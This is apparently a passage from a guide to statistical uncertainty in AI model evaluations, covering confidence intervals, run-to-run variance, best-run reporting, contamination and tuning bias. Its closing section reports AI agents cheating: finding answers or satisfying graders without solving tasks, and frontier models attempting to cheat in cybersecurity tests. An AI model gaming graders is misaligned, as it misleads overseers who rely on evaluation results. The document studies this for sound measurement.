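A reader who sees "no significant difference" between two models needs to know how large a difference the test could have detected. The **power** of a test is the probability that it finds a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Miller adapted the standard formula to AI evaluations. For a difference $\delta$, a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, two models with equal within-item variance need

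$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\sigma_d^2 + 2\sigma_w^2/R)}{\delta^2}$$

items, where $\sigma_d^2$ is the data noise in the difference. The 1.96 limits false alarms and the 0.84 limits misses. For the two models above, with five runs each, detecting a difference of 3 points takes

$$N = \frac{7.85 \times (0.09 + 0.024)}{0.03^2} \approx 990$$

Miller's own example, with slightly different assumptions, gives 969 questions, and he concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. The 100-question test can reliably detect only differences of about 9.5 points or more. A new model that is "not significantly better" than the old one on this test could still be 5 points better. Halving the smallest detectable difference takes four times as many questions.

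Many tests can't reach 1,000 items because each item is expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a set of 510 legal contracts whose labels cost an estimated $2 million, and a test made of 75 machine-learning competitions. Researchers can still report the smallest difference such a test could detect alongside its result.

### Intervals for small tests

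The usual interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the **central limit theorem**, according to which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. The approximation is poor for tests with few items, especially when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model passes 19 items out of 20, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/20}$, or 4.9 points, and the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

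The impossible upper end is a symptom of estimating the standard error from the same few results as the score. The standard error also shrinks as the score approaches 100%. A model whose true accuracy is 80% will sometimes get 19 out of 20 by luck, and its interval will then be too high and too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of tests, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they covered it much less often. Using Student's $t$ does not solve the problem, because the spread of pass-or-fail results depends on their average. When Bowyer and colleagues used $t$ to compare two models on very small tests, the intervals were too wide to be useful.

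Better methods start from the possible true accuracies instead of the observed score. The **Wilson interval** contains every true accuracy $\theta$ for which the observed score $\hat{p}$ would lie within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that $\theta$ itself implies:

$$|\hat{p} - \theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{N}}$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $\theta$, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. With $z = 1.96$ they are

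$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm \frac{z}{2N}\sqrt{4N\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}$$

The interval isn't centred on the score and can't extend below 0% or above 100%. The **Clopper–Pearson interval** uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, so it is usually wider than necessary. A Bayesian can instead assume that every accuracy was equally plausible before the test. After $S$ passes in $N$ trials, the accuracy then follows a beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+N-S$, and the middle 95% of it is the credible interval.

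| Method | 95% interval for 19 passes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 85.4% to 104.6% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 75.1% to 99.9% |
| Bayesian, all accuracies equally plausible beforehand | 76.2% to 98.8% |

The three replacements nearly agree, and all of them include accuracies below 80% as plausible, which the normal approximation excludes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. They accept that the normal approximation is adequate for large tests, but they see no reason to prefer it, since the alternatives are as easy to calculate and no worse. For 830 passes out of 1,000, the Wilson interval is 80.5% to 85.2%, and the normal approximation gives 80.7% to 85.3%.

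Comparisons on small tests have the same weakness. Suppose two models take the same 40 items, and the second passes four that the first fails, while the first passes none that the second fails. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. Yet the normal approximation gives an interval of 0.7 to 19.3 points for the difference, which seems to show that the second model is better. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many methods by simulation and recommends the Bonett–Price interval for paired pass-or-fail results. This method adds one to each count of disagreements and two to the number of items before applying the usual formula. Here it gives −1.5 to 20.6 points, so the models may be equally good.

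Arawjo found that Bonett–Price intervals had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues proposed for paired results. Both papers advise against bootstrap intervals for small tests, although many AI developers use them. In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting with fewer than 100 items. These recommendations apply to tests with one trial per item. Arawjo's software also handles repeated runs, but he leaves validating those intervals to later work.

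### Mixed models and hierarchical Bayesian models

Small tests with repeated runs and grouped items need a method that handles all three at once. One option is a **generalized linear mixed model**, which describes how each result arises instead of only averaging the results. In a simple version, the probability $p_{ij}$ that model $j$ passes item $i$ depends on the model's ability $a_j$ and the item's difficulty $d_i$:

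$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i$$

The left side, the logarithm of the odds, can take any value, so the probability stays between 0 and 1. The analyst estimates each ability separately but treats the difficulties as random draws from a normal distribution. Other terms can represent the prompt or the document that an item came from.

NIST found that mixed models gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, but with narrower intervals. Mixed models also separate the variance between questions from the variance between trials on the same question. The AI models NIST tested scored about 83% on average on two sets of tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other with questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the tables, the AI models tended to pass or fail a given question consistently, but some questions were much harder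 than others. On the logic questions, more of the variation was between trials on the same question. A developer with a budget for more trials could use this to decide whether to write new questions or repeat the old ones. The estimates of each question's difficulty can also help identify faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates had little relation to the question writers' difficulty ratings.

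The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. In the simple version, analysts assume that an item that is harder for one AI model is harder for every other, and that the difficulties follow a bell-shaped curve. The pool in the worked example doesn't fit that curve well, since the model always passes or always fails 76% of the items. NIST claims the gain in precision only for statistical models that are "well specified", and notes that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. Wang reports that two earlier studies had poor results with item response theory, a closely related method, and suggests that prediction noise was too large for reliable estimates of individual items. Analysts sometimes also treat the AI models as a sample from a population. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) questions whether such a population exists,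 because AI models change quickly.

**Hierarchical Bayesian models** have a similar structure but put a probability distribution on every unknown quantity. The UK AI Security Institute built a framework of this kind for nested and expensive evaluations (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*). Its main advantage with little data is **partial pooling**, which moves each estimate towards the average of its group, and moves it further when there are fewer trials. Suppose that the model in the worked example passes an item on all five trials. A simple version of partial pooling weights the item's own result by

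$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/R} = \frac{0.15}{0.162} = 0.93$$

and the overall average of 0.70 by the remaining 0.07, which gives an estimated pass probability of 98% instead of 100%. After a single trial the weight would be only 0.71, and the estimate 91%.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical model's estimates of the performance gain from reasoning changed only a quarter as much as the bootstrap's. This stability is useful, but partial pooling increases it whether or not the assumptions behind the pooling are right. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses similar models to stop testing each item once its credible interval is narrow enough, which saves trials on items with consistent results.

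A report that uses a mixed or hierarchical model should also give the simple average and its standard error. If the two methods give different estimates, readers will know that the result depends on the assumptions.

### When the items are not a random sample

Every standard error for generalized accuracy in this section assumes that the items, or at least the groups of items, are a random sample from some population, which Miller describes as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) object in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that test items generally aren't a random sample of the real-world tasks people care about, which differ from one use to another. They also found that allowing for correlations between items can change the ranking of models on major tests.

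The objection correctly describes how people build tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, the use of items that are easy to get. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, except for one that they had to drop. They call the idea of a wider population an idealisation for this reason, and they report intervals for both kinds of accuracy.

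One response is to report only benchmark accuracy, which doesn't require defining a population of tasks. In the worked example, the interval would be 68% to 72%. This is honest if the report clearly labels the figure as benchmark accuracy, but few readers are interested in only those 100 items. Most will apply the score to other tasks, for which the standard error should be about four times as large.

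It is better to keep the standard error at 4.0 points and explain what it leaves out. It estimates how much the score would vary if someone collected another 100 items in the same way. It doesn't include the error that arises if that method favours some tasks over others. Suppose that 30% of a company's tasks are of a kind that the test omits, and that the model passes only 40% of those. Its accuracy on the company's work would be $0.7 \times 70 + 0.3 \times 40 = 61\%$, so the test score of 70% is 9 points too high. More items from the same source would not reduce this systematic error, so authors should discuss it separately from the standard error.

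Authors who know how the tasks of interest divide into types can sometimes correct the bias from an unrepresentative sample by weighting each type's score by its share of those tasks. Qiu found that choosing software projects at random, regardless of size, made scores on SWE-bench Verified 3 to 4 points too low on average. Weighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of that error. A company can also reweight the scores to match its own mix of tasks if the authors publish results for each task and not just the total.

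Authors can also make the random sample real. They can define a pool of $M$ items, such as every fault reported in a set of software projects last year, and choose $N$ of them by lot. The variance for the pool is then

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\left(1 - \frac{N}{M}\right)\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right]$$

If the pool is very large, this is the formula for generalized accuracy. If the test includes the whole pool, the first term is zero, which leaves the formula for benchmark accuracy. In the worked example, the standard error is 2.9 points for 100 items from a pool of 200. Readers can then check whether the pool resembles the tasks they care about.

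## How much AI results change from run to run

A model's score on the same item can vary from run to run (within-item variance), so its overall score changes when the test is repeated. Researchers who repeated tests saw scores change by less than a tenth of a point on some tests and by several points on others.

### What the measurements found

Some of the best evidence concerns coding agents, which are models that work on a software task in many steps by running commands and editing files. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The settings stayed the same across the ten runs, but the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Five of the combinations show the pattern:

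| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean score (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Lowest to highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 28.8 to 32.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 18.2 to 21.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 21.4 to 26.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 19.8 to 25.2 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 61.8 to 65.0 |

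Across the 12 combinations, the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At a temperature of zero, which should remove chance from the choice of words, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points in three of six combinations. It was never smaller than at the usual temperature.

If an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $1.5 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.1$ points. Two runs of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. If a developer runs an old agent and a new one once each, and the score rises from 31% to 33%, that is very weak evidence that the new agent is better.

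Scores vary more from run to run on tests with fewer questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on six Arabic-language models, gives results from three runs of each model that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices. Almost 90% of the standard deviations across runs were below 1 point. They were largest on a test with 100 questions about long documents, where they averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2. The next largest average was 1.3 points, on a test with 180 questions about Arab culture. On ArabicMMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, the average was less than 0.2.

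The number of questions explains most of this difference. The standard deviation between runs is $\sqrt{\sigma_w^2/N}$, where $\sigma_w^2$ is the within-item variance and $N$ is the number of questions. A standard deviation of 3.1 points on 100 questions implies a within-item variance of about 0.10. The same variance on 14,000 questions would give a standard deviation of 0.26 points.

A standard deviation calculated from three runs is itself uncertain by about 52%. On ArabicMMLU, the standard deviation was 0.03 points for one Jais model and 0.24 for another, a difference that may well be due to chance. Authors can estimate the variation between runs more precisely from the item-by-item results, which include three trials on each of thousands of questions. Calculating both is worthwhile because if the total scores vary more than the item-by-item results predict, something probably affected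 whole runs, such as a slow server.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave AI agents each question 64 times. They used GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. They recommend reporting the **intraclass correlation**, the share of the variance that lies between items:

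$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

A high value means the agent tends to get the same result, pass or fail, each time it attempts a given question. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, shows how much the whole score would vary between runs.

| Test and model (with web search) | Score | ICC | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
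| GAIA level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 4.1 |
| GAIA level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 6.0 |
| FRAMES, GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 3.5 |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 4.2 |

GPT-5's score on the 26 GAIA questions would vary more from run to run than GPT-4o's, although Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the GAIA figures that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable. GPT-4o fails nearly all of the questions, so its results vary little between questions or between runs on the same question. Its intraclass correlation is low because the variance between runs on the same question (the within-item variance) is a large share of a small total. To know how far a score could move, readers need the within-item variance or the standard deviation between runs, as well as the intraclass correlation.

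People who rely on a model often want it to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four similar prompts. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and similar prompts. Much of that drop comes from requiring several correct answers instead of one, since a model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent tries gets all four right 89% of the time ($0.97^4$).

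The family score also mixes variation between runs with variation between prompts. A model that always failed the same 16 prompts, each in a different family, would fail 16 of the 136 families without ever changing an answer. Repeating identical tasks avoids this. In the SWE-bench study, DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times.

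Consistent answers can still be wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered graduate economics problems in five waves. When the problems contained a red herring, accuracy fell from 55% to 44%, but the answers were just as stable, changing less than once per problem on average over the five waves.

### Why the same model gives different results

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* attributes the variation to sampling, hardware, the environment in which the model works, and the evaluation procedure.

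Sampling is the most familiar cause. A language model writes one **token** (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random using those probabilities. The model then calculates the next probabilities from all the text so far, so one different token can change everything after it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent typically diverged at the fifth token.

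A small difference can decide whether the agent succeeds. In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for the first 93 tokens. In one run, the agent then proposed to search for a particular piece of code, searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the other, it proposed to check the source code in general, searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

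Both runs were at a temperature of zero, at which the software always picks the most probable token. Their divergence must have come from somewhere other than random sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces such differences to how servers do arithmetic. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

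$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of $10^{20}$, so it disappears. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the most efficient order of additions depends on the batch size, which varies with how busy the server is. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at different times. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to change which one is most probable.

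Researchers asked a large Qwen model to write about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased the time a server took to answer 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

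Identical answers across runs make an evaluation easier to reproduce and debug, but not more accurate. If a near-tie decides whether the model passes an item, fixing the arithmetic only ensures that the tie is broken the same way every time.

Agents also depend on things outside the model. Websites respond slowly, limit requests or return different results on different days. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped any query still running after 120 seconds and counted it as wrong, so a network delay could turn a correct answer into a failure.

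Memory limits have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The agent worked in a container, an isolated computing environment. Under the strictest setting, the software shut the container down as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, so a brief jump in memory use could end an attempt that was going well. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under this setting, 2.1% when the limit was three times as high, and 0.5% with no limit.

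Tripling the memory limit barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. With further increases, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. Going from the strictest limit to none raised the score by 6 points in total. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, providing five times as much memory added only 1.54 points.

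A memory limit causes some variation between runs, but it also shifts the results of every run made under it. Repeating the test under the same limit doesn't reveal this shift, so readers need to know the limit. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points on such tests until the set-ups are documented and matched.

Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though they have not measured this. Five runs on one quiet afternoon may therefore agree more closely with each other than with a run on a busy morning. Eisenhart and Collé warned about the same problem with physical measurements taken on a single occasion. Spreading the runs over several days gives a more realistic standard deviation.

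Infrastructure problems sometimes prevent trials from running. According to Epoch AI, a research group, such problems limited OpenAI's evaluation of its o3 and o4-mini models to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model that passes 70% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 67% to 71% on all 500. Authors should state how many trials are missing and whether they left those trials out or counted them as wrong.

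Grading can vary too, since an AI grader may accept an answer once and reject it the next time. The Jais team had its graders always pick the most probable token, which removes random sampling but not necessarily differences caused by server load. Automatic checks of computer code can also vary. In Zhou and colleagues' study of LeetCode problems, 7.3% of submissions failed for exceeding a time limit, and identical code can pass or fail such a limit depending on how fast the website's computers are running. Evaluators can measure how much grading varies by grading the same saved answers more than once.

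### Variation between training runs

All of these measurements repeat a test on a finished model. Training also involves chance, for example in the model's starting values and the order of the training data. If a developer trained the model again with a different seed, the new model might score higher or lower. Repeating the test on the first model can't show how large that difference would be.

Whether variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to release a particular model only needs to know about that model. But researchers often claim that a new training method is better, and each trained model is a single observation of that method, no matter how many times they test the model.

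DeepSWE-preview, for example, is a version of Qwen3-32B trained further on coding tasks. Over ten runs each on R2E-Gym, at the temperatures their developers recommend, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% and Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9%. The standard error of the 10.5-point difference is only about 0.7 points for these tasks, so DeepSWE-preview is clearly better under these conditions. But the runs don't show that the same training with another seed would again add 10 points.

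To measure how much the training seed affects results, researchers would have to train several models with different seeds and compare their scores. If the seed alone gives those scores a standard deviation of 2 points, a result from one trained model has a standard error of at least 2 points as a measure of the method, even if that model is tested a thousand times. Training a large model several times is usually too expensive, so researchers who have trained only one should say so and limit their conclusion to that model.

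### Whether repeated runs are worth their cost

Each of the 120 runs in the SWE-bench study used about 210 million tokens. Developers with limited budgets have to choose between more runs and more items.

Zhou and colleagues argue that repetition does little for anyone who wants to know how a model would perform on new problems. One run gives a variance of $(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2)/N$, and unlimited runs would reduce this to $\sigma_b^2/N$. The first figure is $1 + \sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$ times the second. For the median model in their study this ratio was 1.34, so unlimited runs would make the confidence interval narrower by at most

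$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.34}} = 14\%$$

The figure was 23% for the model with the highest ratio. Both numbers depend on the test and the settings. The temperature was 0.3, and each model wrote one program per trial instead of working in many steps. A test with more medium-difficulty problems would benefit more from repetition.

This conclusion concerns a different quantity from the large variation on SWE-bench. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a score on a fixed set of tasks changes between runs, and more runs can make that error as small as desired. The 14% applies to the interval for new problems, where differences between problems usually matter more than differences between runs. Calculating both quantities for both tests shows that the results are compatible. The first column is for a model that passes half of the LeetCode problems and has the median ratio, and the second is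 for DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym.

| Standard error (points) | 99 LeetCode problems | 500 SWE-bench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| These items, one run | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| These items, ten runs | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| New items, one run | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| New items, unlimited runs | 4.3 | 1.5 |

A single run is less repeatable on the LeetCode problems than on SWE-bench, because there are fewer problems. More runs would still barely narrow the interval for new problems, because the choice of 99 problems contributes even more error. On SWE-bench, unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new tasks by about 29%. That figure is rough, because it relies on a standard deviation from ten runs and treats the tasks as independent, although many come from the same software projects.

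The shortage of problems also explains why five runs per model left 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the LeetCode ranking unresolved, including those among the top three models. GPT-4.1 had only a 57% chance of being better than its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini. Adding problems would help more than adding runs, though more runs would still help somewhat because differences in difficulty partly cancel out when two models are tested on the same problems.

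New problems are expensive to write and check, however. Suppose that each one costs $c_p$ and each trial costs $c_g$, so that a test of $N$ items with $R$ runs costs $N(c_p + Rc_g)$. For a fixed budget $B$, the variance is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right)(c_p + Rc_g)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $R$ to zero gives the best number of runs:

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} \times \frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

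With the variances in the LeetCode study, repeating runs becomes worthwhile when adding a new problem takes more effort than about 3.5 trials, and five runs per problem are best when it takes as much effort as about 88. The exact number of runs hardly matters. If adding a problem took as much effort as 880 trials, using five runs instead of the ideal number would widen the interval by only 1.3%.

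If the items already exist and every trial costs the same, testing more items reduces the standard error more than repeating a few. In a 400-trial example from Mustahsan and colleagues, testing 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than testing ten questions 40 times each. Once evaluators have used every item in a published test, they can reduce the error further only by repeating items.

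Repetition is most useful for comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each version, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. With the median of 1.5 points, this gives 9 runs to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 runs to detect 1 point. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs of both versions would take 36,000 attempts, and the result might still not apply to other tasks.

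A few runs are worth doing even when they hardly narrow the interval, because one run isn't enough to estimate the within-item variance. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three. Mustahsan and colleagues say that estimates of the intraclass correlation need 8 to 32 trials to settle, but this is largely a result of their formula. They estimate the between-item variance from the spread of the questions' averages, without subtracting the $\sigma_w^2/R$ that chance adds to that spread. For GPT-5 on GAIA level 3, this mistake should raise the two-trial estimate from 0.63 to 0.69, which is what they found. Zhou and colleagues subtract the chance variation, so they need fewer runs.

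### Reporting the best run

A developer who has run a test several times can publish the average or the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, publishing the best of ten runs adds 2.3 points on average without any improvement in the model.

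Reporting the best run can reverse a comparison. In the SWE-bench results, Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% at a temperature of 0.6 and 22.3% at a temperature of zero. But its best run at zero scored 25.2%, so a developer who compared that run with the average at 0.6 would wrongly conclude that zero was the better setting. Reporting the best run also favours agents whose scores vary more, because a larger standard deviation gives a higher maximum.

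A developer can inflate a result without deliberately picking the best score. Suppose they repeat any run that scores below the model's true average, perhaps because they suspect a technical fault, and publish the second result instead. This raises the published score by 0.4 standard deviations on average, or 0.6 points here. Developers can prevent this by deciding on the number of runs beforehand and publishing all of them. If a fault spoils a run, they can explain the fault and apply the same check to runs with high scores.

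**Pass@k** counts a task as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds, so it differs from the score of the best run. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, the best of ten complete runs scored 37.0%, but pass@5 was 52.9%. Pass@k is useful when someone can check the attempts and keep a correct one. Otherwise, it overstates what users will get.

The best result from a set of runs can also be useful. In a UK AI Security Institute test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives the fastest time in its headline and also reports the median, about 15 hours. Someone planning defences may want to know the fastest time, while someone comparing two models needs the median.

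### What to state about the runs

Readers need the number of runs and the spread of their scores to tell a real difference from luck. Listing every score is best when there are only a few runs, because a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very imprecise. Readers also need to know whether the published score is a mean, a median or the best run, and whether the authors left out any runs.

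The spread across runs reflects only what changed between them, so authors have to list what they held fixed. On R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures but lost by 3.1 points at temperature zero. Ten runs at either setting would not have revealed the result at the other. The list should include the trained model, prompts, scaffold, temperature, time and memory limits, grader, and dates of the runs.

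For the 100-item test in the earlier example, a developer might write, "The model passed an average of 70% of the items over five runs, which scored 67%, 70%, 73%, 69% and 71%. We chose the number of runs in advance. We used the same trained model and settings each time, ran the test on five different days, and counted trials that timed out as failures." Readers can calculate from the five scores that the average has a standard error of 1.0 point for these 100 items. To judge how the model would do on similar items, they also need the standard error for that case, which is 4.0 points, or the results for each item so that they can calculate it.

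## Known sources of bias in AI evaluations and the checks a report should show

Repeating the 100-item test, even a thousand times, would not reveal that the answer key is wrong or that the model saw the questions in training. A larger test makes these systematic errors more misleading, because it narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 65% and a bias adds 5 points, so the test gives 70% on average. With 100 items and five runs, the standard error is 4.0 points. A typical 95% interval then runs from 62% to 78%, and about 76% of such intervals contain the true value. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and a typical interval runs from 67.5% to 72.5%, but only about 2% of such intervals contain the true value.

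The larger test is still slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 5.2 points instead of 6.4. But its narrow interval leads readers to rule out the right answer, while the smaller test's wide interval usually includes it. The report therefore needs an error budget that covers each known bias.

### Test items in the training data

A model trained on a test item can recall the answer instead of working it out, which raises its score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured this **contamination** in four base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model then wrote out the whole item with its reference answer. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base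 reproduced 96% of the items and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

The 16.6-point drop isn't an estimate of ERNIE's bias, because ERNIE might have solved many of the leaked items anyway. On GSM8K, a school maths test, 80.1% of the items leaked and the score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. ERNIE got about 86% of the other items right (17.2 out of 19.9), compared with 92% of the leaked ones. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it got 97% of the other items right and 99% of the leaked ones. Either ERNIE could solve most of the leaked items without having memorised them, or it had seen the others too and the strict matching rule missed them.

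*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect of contamination in a controlled experiment with two copies of a small Qwen model. One copy was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six entire tests. The contaminated copy scored 53.3% on average and the clean one 42.5%. The gain was 18 points on one maths contest and zero on another, so authors cannot correct for contamination by subtracting a standard amount.

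The best check for bias from test items in the training data is to use new items of the same kind that no developer has seen. NIST started a voluntary programme on this principle in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Developers who can search their own training data might write, "We found six of the 100 items in the training data. The score is 70% with them and 68% without them. We could not search the data we licensed from other companies."

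### Tuning on the items used for the final score

A developer can also inflate a score by trying several prompts on the test and keeping the one that scores highest. If the developer runs ten equally good prompts once each on the 100 items, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and the highest score will be about 3.8 points too high on average.

The closest case that has been measured is developers optimising a whole model for a familiar test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* retested two models on 89 coding tasks after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%. Part of each drop may have occurred because the changed tasks are harder. A model released before the original tasks were published would be a good control, since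 it can't have been optimised for them.

For prompts and settings, the remedy is to tune on some items and score on others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance from July 2026 by a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls the failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends three sets with no items in common:

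| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Trying things out and reading the model's answers |
| Tuning | 70 to 80% of items | Choosing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20 to 30% of items | The final score only |

These proportions make the score from a small test much less precise. If the developer keeps only 25 of the 100 items for the final score, the standard error for one run rises from 4.6 to 9.2 points. That is larger than the combined effect of the original random error and the 3.8-point bias, about 6.0 points. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. Tuning on 20 items and scoring on the other 80 would give a standard error of 5.1 points and no tuning bias.

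The report could then state, "We chose the prompt from four candidates, using items that do not count towards the score. We fixed every setting before we ran the scored items."

### Shortcuts

AI agents sometimes earn credit without doing the task, either by finding the answer somewhere or by satisfying the grader without solving the problem. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in December 2025, searched records of past tests for both types. They found each type in 0.1 to 0.3% of the records from two public tests and in 4.8% of those from an internal test. These figures are minimums.

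Models try to cheat more often than they succeed, and an attempt inflates the score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests. The rates of attempts ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

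Shortcuts can make a result almost impossible to interpret when they cluster on the most informative tasks. METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's **time horizon**, the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate depended on how METR scored the runs with shortcuts:

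| Runs with shortcuts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

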